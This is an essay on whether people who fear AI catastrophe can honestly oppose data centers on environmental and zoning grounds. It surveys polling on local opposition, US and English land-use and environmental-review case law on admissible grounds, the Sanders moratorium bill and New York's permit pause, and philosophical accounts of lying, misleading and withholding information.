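# The ethics of fighting AI risk with environmental and zoning arguments

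## Data-center opposition and the people who fear AI itself

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The largest, called hyperscale, hold tens of thousands of servers and usually serve a single technology company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. In the United States, building one normally requires approval from a town, city or county, and residents in hundreds of places now oppose these projects. They complain mostly about noise, water, land and electricity bills. A much smaller number of people object because they believe that advanced AI, which companies build and run in data centers, could cause a catastrophe. That argument is of little use before a zoning board, so people who believe it may be tempted to talk about noise and water instead. It is an open question whether they can do that honestly and whether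 it would achieve anything.

AI developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it. In training, a program processes huge amounts of text and other data, repeatedly predicting what comes next and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce its error. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put them on one campus. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less computation per answer but continues around the clock. Other things equal, more computation has tended to produce a more capable model, and demand has kept growing. A large AI campus can draw several hundred megawatts, as much electricity as a few hundred thousand American homes.

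People with AI-risk aims want to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, in this context by slowing or limiting its development. Andy Masley is a blogger who has built a following by correcting claims about data centers' environmental effects. He is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and he also worries about advanced AI. The dangers he lists are people using AI maliciously, a slow drift into rule by AI processes that nobody can understand, a permanent totalitarian government, and AI systems that pursue their own goals at humanity's expense.

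Data centers are an obvious target for people who take those dangers seriously. Anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but a data center needs land, a grid connection and a permit, and everybody can see it. Fewer data centers would mean less computation, and perhaps more time for safety research and for legislatures to act.

Masley doubts that local refusals help. He expects a data center refused in one place to be built somewhere else. He also thinks that restrictions mostly affect the buildings that serve users, while frontier training, where most dangerous capabilities appear, happens at perhaps a dozen campuses that, as far as he knows, no refusal has affected. He sees some safety value in keeping training at those few giant, visible campuses, because scattering the chips among smaller buildings would make training runs harder to find. He thinks a national moratorium (a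 temporary halt on permits or construction) could be good policy if it came with strict export controls to keep China from catching up.

### The scale of the opposition

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in a survey conducted March 2–18, 2026, which asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 27% were in favor and 71% were opposed, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Gallup modeled the question on one it asks about nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

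Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has a longer series of polls. Four times in twelve months it asked voters, in the same words, whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports the results. In August 2025 voters were evenly split, 43% in support and 42% opposed. Opposition reached 51% by February 2026 and about 70% in May. In the latest round, which covered 2,045 registered voters from August 8 to 13, three-quarters were opposed and more than six in ten were strongly opposed. Money does not seem to persuade many of them. In October Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment would persuade them to accept a data center nearby. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that a majority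 said no amount would.

Poll results vary with the wording of the question. Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked about a data center three miles from home and found 50% opposed in October, up from 28% in January. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey for the AI-policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked registered voters about a project whose developer had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure and go through a public review. On those terms, 58% would let the project proceed and 24% would stop it. That is a large difference from Gallup's 71%, and it helps distinguish between kinds of opponents, because none of those conditions addresses a fear of AI catastrophe.

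Few opponents are speaking from experience, either. Only 8% of Americans say they know for sure that they live near a data center (Fortune, 2026), although about 38% live within five miles of one.

Local governments have followed their voters. The US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, cited in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026), had recorded 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 by December 2, 2026. The tracker counts regulations as well as moratoria, so fewer places have an actual moratorium. In August, Heatmap counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned construction. Caltech researchers list moratoria in both heavily Democratic urban counties and heavily Republican rural ones. At the state level, New York Governor Kathy Hochul in July ordered a pause of up to a year on new state environmental permits.

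Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures for Newsweek in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and found that voters took the restrictive side in all but one. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures, treating four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, as four votes. Restriction won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Margins were larger when the question was more concrete. Restriction averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers at all and 79% in votes on specific projects. Bans above a size limit, most often 25 megawatts (about the average draw of 20,000 homes), got 71%. Procedural rules that didn't mention data centers got 51%, and the one measure that lost, in Harwood, North Dakota, was of this kind.

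### Who the opponents are

Most of the movement consists of residents, many of whom only want to stop a single local project. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, described them to Axios as people seeking help to stop "the industrialization of their communities". Some have professional support. Whalen (2026) reported in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that in Ohio, where 21 municipalities voted, a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped local leaders draft the ballot language.

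Environmental organizations have wider goals. Food & Water Watch is one of hundreds of groups in the Stop Data Centers Coalition, whose partners have signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the November votes to Black environmental organizers' years-long fight over pollution and utility costs.

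Critics of corporate power overlap heavily with the environmentalists. In a commentary for OtherWords, the journalist Sonali Kolhatkar calls data centers symbols of how AI companies are gambling with the country's economic stability, and quotes a Food & Water Watch official who accuses the industry of offering "open bribes" to governments. The subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First supplies this camp with figures, such as Georgia's estimate that data-center tax breaks cost it $2.5 billion in one year.

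Some people who oppose data centers because of AI risk campaign openly on catastrophic risk, through groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. Moving a project two hundred miles away would satisfy a typical local resident, but opponents concerned with AI risk would gain nothing from it. In this respect they are closer to the environmental coalition, which also wants a national halt. Not all groups that work on AI policy want to block construction. Americans for Responsible Innovation promotes a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that would give voters a say in the process, affordable electricity and disclosure of public costs, and would let projects that meet its terms go ahead.

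### What opponents give as their reasons

In April 2026 Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their position on data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with water and energy at 18% each. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or a preference for other uses of the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

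Gallup's results don't show exactly how many opponents cited AI itself, because Gallup counted negative views of AI and specific concerns about AI separately and didn't publish the overlap. In a separate post on the causes of the backlash, Masley puts the total between 14% and 27% of opponents. Other surveys give similar figures. When an October poll by the firm TrueDot asked voters about their worries, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, while AI harms and strain on the grid were each at 15%. OpenAI paid for that poll, so its results warrant some caution, though its figure for AI harms is within Masley's range. "AI harms" also covers much more than catastrophe. In the open-ended answers to a Heatmap poll, Masley found very few that reflected an AI-safety outlook.

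On another reading, complaints about water and noise express a wider dread of AI. The best evidence for this is a randomized survey experiment for the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, which compared how people judge data centers with how they judge distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but that when they judge a data center they are judging the AI industry as a whole. The same university's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that close to 80% of opponents considered all five factors on its list, including AI development.

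That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people readily credit almost any factor that a pollster names. TrueDot showed this by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first gave the other half the chance to answer that the issue had not influenced them at all, and only 33% of them reported any influence. When the Virginia researchers made the question open-ended, the opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment".

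The timing is also evidence against the rival reading. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in the four months to July 2026, while the share of Americans who think the government has done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Masley similarly says that the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since ChatGPT was released. He adds that Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country, which would be strange if people were using buildings to punish technology companies. He thinks a better explanation is years of news coverage about local harms, much of which he considers misleading, though he admits that this conclusion is convenient for him.

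Flat attitudes toward AI are stronger evidence that AI didn't cause the surge in opposition than that it played no part, since people already worried about AI could have turned against data centers once they started to arrive. Masley concedes that people like an "AI data center" noticeably less than a traditional one. But even if dislike of AI fully explained the opposition, that would not make AI risk the movement's concern, because people can resent the AI industry over jobs or subsidies. Masley observes that many of the angriest opponents think AI is useless, which is close to the opposite of thinking it could overpower humanity.

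### Proxy advocacy and how common it is

Proxy advocacy means publicly arguing for a decision on grounds other than one's main reason for wanting it. For example, a woman who fears that AI will escape human control might learn of a data-center campus planned in the next county and speak at the hearing about the aquifer. Even if everything she says is true and she sincerely cares about the aquifer, this is proxy advocacy, because her main reason for opposing the campus is her fear of AI. Her neighbor, who is slightly nervous about AI but mainly dreads the hum of the cooling fans, can object to the noise without being a proxy advocate. A rough test is whether a person would still oppose the project if the stated problem were solved. The woman would still oppose it if the water supply were secure, but the neighbor would stop objecting if the fans were quiet.

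Individuals have proposed this tactic on internet forums. The most direct testimony on whether organizations use it comes from Masley, who writes that he knows of no AI-safety group that spreads false environmental claims about data centers, and that most of those he knows will patiently explain why the popular claims about water are wrong. He says nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has asked him to keep quiet about the statistics to slow AI down. He also thinks honesty serves the cause better.

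Masley is well placed to know, but he belongs to the community he is vouching for and says openly that he wants to show it in a good light. More importantly, his testimony is about false claims. The woman at the hearing made none, and a group that cared mainly about AI but argued only from accurate figures on water and noise would fit his description. Polls cannot settle the matter either, because a respondent who hides a fear of AI behind a complaint about water is counted as concerned about water.

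Accusations of hidden motives are already part of the fight, but they concern Chinese influence rather than AI risk. Industry groups claim that accounts with links to China are stirring up the opposition on social media, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, but admit that they cannot say how many of the posts come from there. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called the charge "lazy and insulting" to communities with real concerns. Nobody has counted the opponents with AI-risk aims either. They are probably a small fraction of the opposition nationally, but a handful of them could matter at a zoning hearing, which may have only a few dozen speakers.

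## What a permit decision may take into account

State law limits both what a zoning board decides and the reasons it may use to refuse a building. An admissible ground is a reason on which the law lets a particular body base a permit decision. Noise is an admissible ground nearly everywhere in the United States. The danger that an AI system might escape human control probably isn't one, at least when a board is ruling on a single building. Congress or a state legislature, however, can act on that danger openly.

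Zoning rests on the police power, government's general power to protect health, safety, morals and welfare. The power belongs to the states, which give local governments varying shares of it. Alabama lets its cities and towns zone but gives most counties no zoning authority, so those counties can't regulate data centers at all, according to WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026). In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld zoning and set a lenient test. A zoning rule is invalid only if it is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to health, safety, morals or welfare. "Arbitrary" means, roughly, that no reasonable official could have thought the rule would serve those purposes.

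### One application in Georgia

In 2025 developers wanted to build the Bolingbroke Tech Center, a 1.1-gigawatt data center, on 900 acres of mostly wooded land in Monroe County, Georgia. A zoning ordinance divides land into districts and lists the uses each district allows. The land's district did not allow a data center, so the developers had to ask the county to rezone it.

Monroe County's Planning and Zoning Board heard the data center's rezoning application first, on July 28. Charles Ingram, who had a stake in the project, described what it could do for the community. Residents of the area, which has large houses and riding stables, opposed the plan. GPB's *Monroe County data center loses zoning vote in face of community opposition* (2025) reports that the application lost the board's vote, but the elected County Commission still had the final say. The commission unanimously refused the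 rezoning on August 5, and Blankenship (2025) describes residents cheering the vote.

Georgia law requires local governments to adopt written standards for such decisions. A common list comes from a statute written for the state's largest counties. It covers whether the new use would suit neighboring property, whether it would overburden streets, utilities or schools, whether the owner can already make reasonable economic use of the land, and whether the change fits the land-use plan. The last item covers other conditions, but only those that affect the use and development of the property.

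A developer who loses before the commission can sue in the county's superior court. Georgia courts presume that the existing zoning is valid unless the owner shows by clear and convincing evidence that it significantly harms the owner and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morality or welfare. The judge doesn't decide whether the commission chose wisely. Such a suit is hard to win if the commission heard real evidence about roads and wells.

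Six months later the city of Forsyth, the county seat, made the opposite decision about a different data center. The owners of a 1,632-acre property had filed one application to move several parcels into an agricultural district, to match the rest of the property, and another to build data centers and substations, which the city's code allows in agricultural districts only as "conditional uses" (City of Forsyth, 2026). On February 2, 2026, the council approved the rezoning despite the objections of many residents and the recommendation of its own planning board (Blankenship, 2026). The project came with a promise to quintuple tax revenue.

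### The reasons that different decisions require

The Forsyth owners had to file twice because a rezoning and a conditional use are legally different. A rezoning changes the rules for a piece of land, so most state courts treat it as legislation. Council members may weigh broad policy and listen to their constituents, and they seldom have to prove their reasons. A court will uphold the decision if its merits are fairly debatable. A few states are stricter, including Oregon, whose Supreme Court held in *Fasano v. Board of County Commissioners* (1973) that officials who rezone a single property are judging one owner's case and must base the decision on evidence and established criteria.

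A special permit, which many codes call a conditional-use permit, allows a use that the ordinance already accepts in a district if the applicant meets certain conditions. The decision is quasi-judicial, meaning that the board applies set criteria to evidence about one application. The board must usually make findings, which are statements of fact that connect the evidence to each criterion. A reviewing court checks whether substantial evidence supports the findings. Substantial evidence is enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one.

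Rules on evidence can be strict. In North Carolina, an applicant who offers substantial evidence on every criterion is entitled to the permit unless opponents offer substantial evidence against it. State law also excludes the opinions of ordinary residents on property values, traffic danger and anything else that would normally require an expert. A resident who wanted to testify about AI risk would need expert credentials, and the testimony would have to be relevant to one of the permit criteria.

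Voters don't have to give reasons. In Trenton, Ohio, residents spent months fighting a 250-megawatt data center and then petitioned for a charter amendment to ban any over 25 megawatts. A man who lives half a mile from the site wanted the ban "because of its location, not about what it is", according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Someone who objected to data centers themselves could have signed the same petition. The petitioners' motives were also irrelevant when the city council rejected the petition in August for having too few signatures. WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) describes a dispute over who counts as an "elector". In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the US Supreme Court let another Ohio city put rezonings to a popular vote, though it noted that a landowner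 could still challenge an arbitrary result.

A moratorium must be justified by the government's need for time. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, state law nearly always requires the local government to find that it needs the pause to study a land use or finish new rules, and requires the moratorium to have a definite end date, a nondiscriminatory scope and a valid public purpose. Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026 to ensure "the productive and healthy development of data centers within the City". A supporter motivated by AI risk wants the delay for its own sake, and would not consider any later development healthy unless AI itself had become safer.

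### Why AI catastrophe fails as a ground

Zoning is about whether a use belongs in a particular place. A data center's fans are louder for people who live closer, so noise is a reason to build it somewhere else. If a model trained there escaped its developers' control or helped someone make a weapon, the neighbors would be in no more danger than people on another continent, so that risk gives a board no reason to prefer one parcel to another. Courts also hold that zoning regulates how land is used, not who uses it, and a building that trains a frontier model may look just like one that stores hospital records from the outside.

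This objection isn't conclusive, because the danger does come from work done in the building, and officials sometimes have to consider catastrophic accidents. Boston University planned a laboratory in a crowded part of Boston for work on some of the world's deadliest pathogens. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), Massachusetts's highest court faulted the state for approving an environmental report that had not analyzed the release of a contagious pathogen or whether the harm would be smaller at a less crowded site. The location mattered, however, because a pathogen would reach the neighbors first. Greenhouse gases are a closer parallel to AI risk, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Agencies in New York and California still consider those emissions when they review projects under state environmental-review laws, but no such law mentions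 AI catastrophe.

Local permit criteria don't mention AI risk either. *Data Center Ordinance Update #6* (Trottier, 2026) describes a typical set from Monticello, Minnesota, which covers setbacks, height, lighting, noise and landscaping. But many codes add a general requirement that a use must not harm public health, safety or welfare. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the US Supreme Court called the public welfare a broad concept that includes spiritual and aesthetic values as well as physical and monetary ones. Human extinction would harm public welfare, but a judge would probably still read the general requirement in light of the specific ones around it. If "welfare" covered every consequence of what people do in a building, a board could refuse a bank a permit because it disliked the bank's loans.

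A council could try to fix this by writing AI into its code, for example by requiring the operator of a large data center to publish a plan for controlling dangerous models. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* advises cities to adopt strong local goals, such as Phoenix's clean-air goals, so that they can reject applications that fall short. A goal about AI safety would be much harder to defend, because the developer could argue that the power to regulate land does not include the power to regulate software. State law could also preempt, or displace, the local rule. West Virginia has already barred local governments from placing any limits on certain large data-center projects. Federal law likewise reserves nuclear safety to federal regulators, which helped defeat Vermont's attempt to close the Vermont Yankee plant.

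The remaining difficulty is evidence. A county board has no expertise in AI, and may have none in hydrology, but it can hear expert witnesses on both. A witness on AI would struggle to connect the general danger to the building under review. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital described its tenant only as a large American public company and named Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon, Meta and CoreWeave as examples of firms that could lease a project of that size. Nobody at the hearing could have established whether the building would train frontier models or run office software, and a tenant can change its workload after it has the permit. Estimates of catastrophic risk cover AI as a whole, and nobody has a credible figure for how much one more campus adds.

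All of these objections are weaker when a council is making general law. The US Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that courts reviewing ordinary economic legislation under the federal constitution do not require evidence and accept reasonable speculation. On June 1, 2026, councilmember Kim-Khánh Văn of Renton, Washington, proposed a data-center moratorium, saying she was "very concerned given AI is rapidly moving faster than what we can anticipate". The council voted unanimously to have the city start work on one, according to Auburn Reporter's *Renton City Council sets AI data center moratorium in motion* (2026). Văn did not mention catastrophe, and the city would still need findings about land use. A local ban that openly cited AI catastrophe would have a fair chance of surviving a federal constitutional challenge, though state law would be the more likely obstacle.

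### Fear and distant effects in environmental review

Large projects may also need an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, but not to choose the greenest option. It doesn't apply to a county zoning board, but federal judges applying it have had to decide how far fear and distant harm count, and an objection based on AI risk raises the same questions.

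On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The other was shut down at the time. When its owner wanted to restart it, a residents' group argued that doing so would cause severe psychological distress and damage the surrounding communities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to take evidence on this, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the Commission in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

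In his opinion, Justice William Rehnquist accepted that health can include psychological health. But NEPA covers effects on the physical environment, and he held that there must be "a reasonably close causal relationship" between a physical change and the harm. Here the restart would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. "A risk is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world," Rehnquist wrote, so the chain was too long. He agreed that whether a technology's gains are worth its risks may be an important question of public policy, but considered it separate from NEPA's central question.

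The opinion also quotes Senator Henry Jackson, one of NEPA's main sponsors, who told colleagues that government should not start actions that "endanger the continued existence or the health of mankind". Those words seem to strongly favor an argument about extinction, but Rehnquist used the passage to make the opposite point by emphasizing Jackson's next words, about damage to the air, land and water.

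*Metropolitan Edison* excludes from consideration only the harm caused by fear of an accident. In a footnote, Rehnquist called the effects that would follow if an accident actually happened "an entirely different case", and the Commission had studied several possible accidents. A resident who loses sleep over AI therefore has no claim under the ruling, but it doesn't settle a resident's argument that an AI system could disable a hospital's power supply.

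Misuse of an AI model, like a terrorist attack on a nuclear site, depends on somebody else's decision to do harm. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must study such attacks. The Ninth Circuit rejected the Commission's reasons for not studying them in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). The Third Circuit, relying on *Metropolitan Edison*, held in 2009 that an attack was too remote from the Commission's licensing decision to require study.

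In 2025, the US Supreme Court made it harder to raise a project's distant effects. Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway into the Uinta Basin, mainly to carry crude oil. The federal Surface Transportation Board studied the railway in detail, but a federal appeals court ruled that it should have done more to examine the oil drilling the line would encourage and the distant refining. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. They held that the Board did not have to consider the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study.

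According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, four justices joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion and three agreed only with the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for those three, reasoned that the Board was not responsible for the consequences of what other people would do with the oil, because it could not lawfully reject a railway on that basis. That reasoning closely fits a zoning board, which has no authority over what a company does with a trained model.

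Kavanaugh said that a project's own effects can count even if they appear later or far away, as when polluted runoff flows down a river. An opponent of a data center could argue that training a model is part of the project because it happens inside the building, unlike drilling at the far end of a railway. But the harm would usually depend on later choices by developers and users, which makes it more like the refining of oil carried by the railway. It would also have to be a harm to the physical environment. Because courts defer so much to agencies, a lawsuit over an agency's failure to consider AI catastrophe would very likely fail.

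### England

An English planning authority must decide an application according to its development plan unless "material considerations" indicate otherwise. In *Stringer v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court defined these broadly, as any consideration that relates to the use and development of land. Courts determine whether a consideration is material, and the planning authority then decides how much weight, if any, to give it. The UK Supreme Court enforced the limit in *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019). A company proposing a wind turbine had promised part of its revenue to a community fund. The court held that the council should not have counted the money in the turbine's favor, because the payments had nothing to do with the use of the land. The same limit would apply to an objection to a data center that was really about what AI might do to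 the world.

English law allows planning decisions to give more weight to public fear than NEPA does. In *Gateshead MBC v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1994), a case about a clinical-waste incinerator, the Court of Appeal held that public concern is a material consideration but cannot be conclusive if it is unjustified. Three years later, in a case from Newport about a chemical-waste plant, the same court ruled that it was legally wrong to assume that unfounded public fear could never justify a refusal. Later decisions have required the fear to concern the use of the land and to have some reasonable basis. Neighbors frightened of a data center could therefore ask an English council to consider their fear, but a council that refused permission because of a fear of AI in general would probably lose the appeal. Under national policy, councils should also assume that other regulators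 will do their jobs. In December 2024 the government added data centers to the uses for which councils should find suitable sites.

*Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024) is the most helpful English case for anyone who wants distant effects considered. Surrey had approved oil production at Horse Hill after an environmental assessment that covered emissions from the site but not from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the approval, and the UK Supreme Court ruled for her three to two. The court held that the emissions from burning the oil were an effect of the project, because everyone agreed that people would burn it and the emissions were easy to estimate. The council had to assess those emissions before deciding, but it could still have granted permission.

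Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, contrasted oil with a material such as steel, which manufacturers can turn into many different things. On present evidence, a trained model is much more like steel, because people can use it in many ways and no accepted method exists for estimating the harm that a particular data center's models will do. *Finch* is more useful to campaigners who object to the emissions from a data center's power supply.

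### How the limits affect opponents and towns

Some residents apply these limits to themselves. Tucson, Arizona, collected public comments in early 2026 while drafting rules for large data centers. In the City of Tucson's *Feedback Received on Large Scale Datacenters* (2026), one resident wrote that the main subjects they had wanted to discuss were "outside of scope", and listed the AI bubble and the electricity costs that utilities pass on to consumers. They also sent the city a video about the hacking of surveillance cameras and added, "I know that is not zoning either". None of these concerns was about AI catastrophe, but a resident with that fear would have had the same problem. The commenter may have conceded too much, since Tucson was writing general rules and had more freedom than a board ruling on one permit.

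Other Tucson comments were less restrained. One person did "not think there should be any data centers ever". Another proposed that the city treat data centers like Planned Parenthood, with rules about hallway sizes, bathrooms and ceiling heights, apparently referring to state building requirements that made abortion clinics hard to operate. A third pointed out that other Arizona cities had used large setbacks to try to "kill infrastructure they don't like".

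Advice written for opponents recommends making the same selection deliberately. One version, which never mentions AI, warns residents that if they tell a city that data centers shouldn't exist, they will lose to arguments about property rights and economic development. It tells them instead to present a data center as a land use that burdens a community out of proportion to its local benefits, and to talk about strain on the grid, water, constant noise, poor use of valuable land, and the homes and businesses that could have used the same power and water.

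A city may be able to ban data centers outright, at least in some states. Blake Hudson, dean of Samford University's law school, told WBHM that Alabama cities can generally ban a use if the ban protects public health, safety or welfare. Voters in Monterey Park, California, have already passed a permanent ban on data centers. Kellen Zale, who teaches land-use law at the University of Houston, warned that a landowner could respond to an outright ban by claiming compensation, on the theory that the government has taken something of value. Zale said a city can achieve nearly the same result with less legal risk by requiring so much distance between data centers and other uses that no suitable site remains.

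Michigan gives towns less discretion to exclude a land use. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for Related Digital's data center. Landowners and a company affiliated with the developer sued within days, Planet Detroit reported, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate land use. A Michigan statute forbids zoning that totally excludes a use for which there is a demonstrated need in the township or the surrounding area, unless the township has no appropriate site for it. Township treasurer Jennifer Zink had argued that demand for data centers was regional and that Saline Township had no specific need for one. Her argument addressed at most part of the statute's test, because need in the surrounding area also counts.

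The township had also given ordinary planning reasons. Zink said that the fire department was not prepared for the project and that the project conflicted with the township's master plan. Even so, in October the township agreed to a settlement that let construction go ahead in return for payments for fire protection and farmland preservation, among other things. A refusal based on AI risk would have put the township in a worse position, because that reason applies equally to every site in the township, and giving it would have come close to admitting the exclusion that the landowners alleged.

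### Legislatures can name the danger

A member of Congress can cite AI risk more freely than a permitting official can. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026. Its findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity, an estimate no court would require Sanders to prove. They also cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Many of the other findings are about jobs and the wealth of technology executives.

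The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. One is federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". Others would protect workers and privacy, keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities approve or reject them. The bill would also require quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, which are mostly the kind of facts that zoning boards already hear. It would not require reports on which models a company trains there or how dangerous they are, even though one of its conditions concerns that danger.

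New York has kept the two subjects apart. Governor Hochul's July pause, Executive Order 62, covers data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order cites electric reliability, rising utility bills, limited grid capacity, freshwater use and wider environmental effects, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). Grid demand added to the urgency. Projects totaling nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections in May, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to figures from the order in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

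During the pause, the state will prepare a general study of data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) adds that the order doesn't affect local government permits and that the public will be able to comment on the study. Those effects are suitable grounds for pausing the permits in question, because the state's environmental agency issues them under environmental laws. Refusing to process a water permit because of the risk of AI catastrophe would have invited a lawsuit.

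Hochul's announcement also addressed advanced AI, but through a different body. King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, reports that a new state office will begin to implement the RAISE Act, a law signed in 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New Yorkers who fear a loss of control over AI can raise that concern with the new office, while environmental officials and local boards still decide on building permits.

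## When arguing from a reason that is not one's own is deceptive

Choosing among true arguments is normal in public life. People don't call a lawyer dishonest for leaving out a weak argument. A resident who fears AI but talks to a zoning board about noise might say she is doing the same thing, since the board can act on noise but not on AI. Her listeners may still come away with a false idea of what she wants. Whether she has deceived them depends partly on the definition of deception, which philosophers dispute.

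### Lying, misleading, withholding and pretext

According to the philosopher James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. By this definition the prisoner lied, although he deceived nobody about where the comrade was.

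Philosophers disagree about how much doubt turns a statement into a lie. Thomas Carson thinks a false statement can be a lie if the speaker merely doesn't believe it, or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who assert something without qualification are lying if they have no view on whether it is true. This matters at public hearings, where speakers often repeat numbers they found online. A speaker who believes a wrong number is only mistaken, but one who suspects it is wrong and repeats it without saying so is lying by Carson's standard, though perhaps not by the usual one.

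A second dispute is whether liars must intend to deceive. Carson describes a student who falsely tells a dean that he didn't cheat. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because he knows the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson calls this a lie because the student has "warranted" his statement, or guaranteed its truth. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), similarly defines lying as saying something one believes false in what one takes to be a warranting context. But Carson thinks two hardened negotiators who each name a false "final" price may not be lying, since neither expects the other to be truthful. Exaggeration at a heated zoning hearing is harder to excuse in this way, because a board that must base its findings on testimony relies on it, and witnesses at quasi-judicial hearings often speak under oath.

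Misleading means causing a false belief without asserting anything one believes false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Most philosophers would not call her answer a lie, but Saul argues that misleading is usually no better than lying. In one of her cases, a cook who has used peanut oil truthfully tells a guest with a deadly peanut allergy that he didn't put any peanuts in the meal, which endangers the guest as much as a lie would.

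Other philosophers think lying is distinctive because it betrays trust. Charles Fried wrote that people who assert something invite others to believe it more on their word than on the evidence. In a zoning case, an acoustics study gives a board evidence it can check, while a woman who says the fans will ruin her sleep is asking the board to trust her.

A lie, as usually defined, requires a statement, so withholding information is not lying. But silence sometimes counts as a statement. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand in response to questions put to the jurors as a false answer, and therefore as perjury.

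Withholding information may also be deceptive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought that people can deceive by letting someone continue to believe something false. They also counted keeping someone from learning a truth as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes the view that deliberate withholding is deception when "the person not informed is misled into drawing a false conclusion" and the person withholding wants that result. This is a sensible rule for a hearing. A board member who has no idea why a woman opposes a project is merely uninformed. She deceives him if he assumes that she lives near the fans and wants to sleep, and she keeps quiet so that he will go on assuming it.

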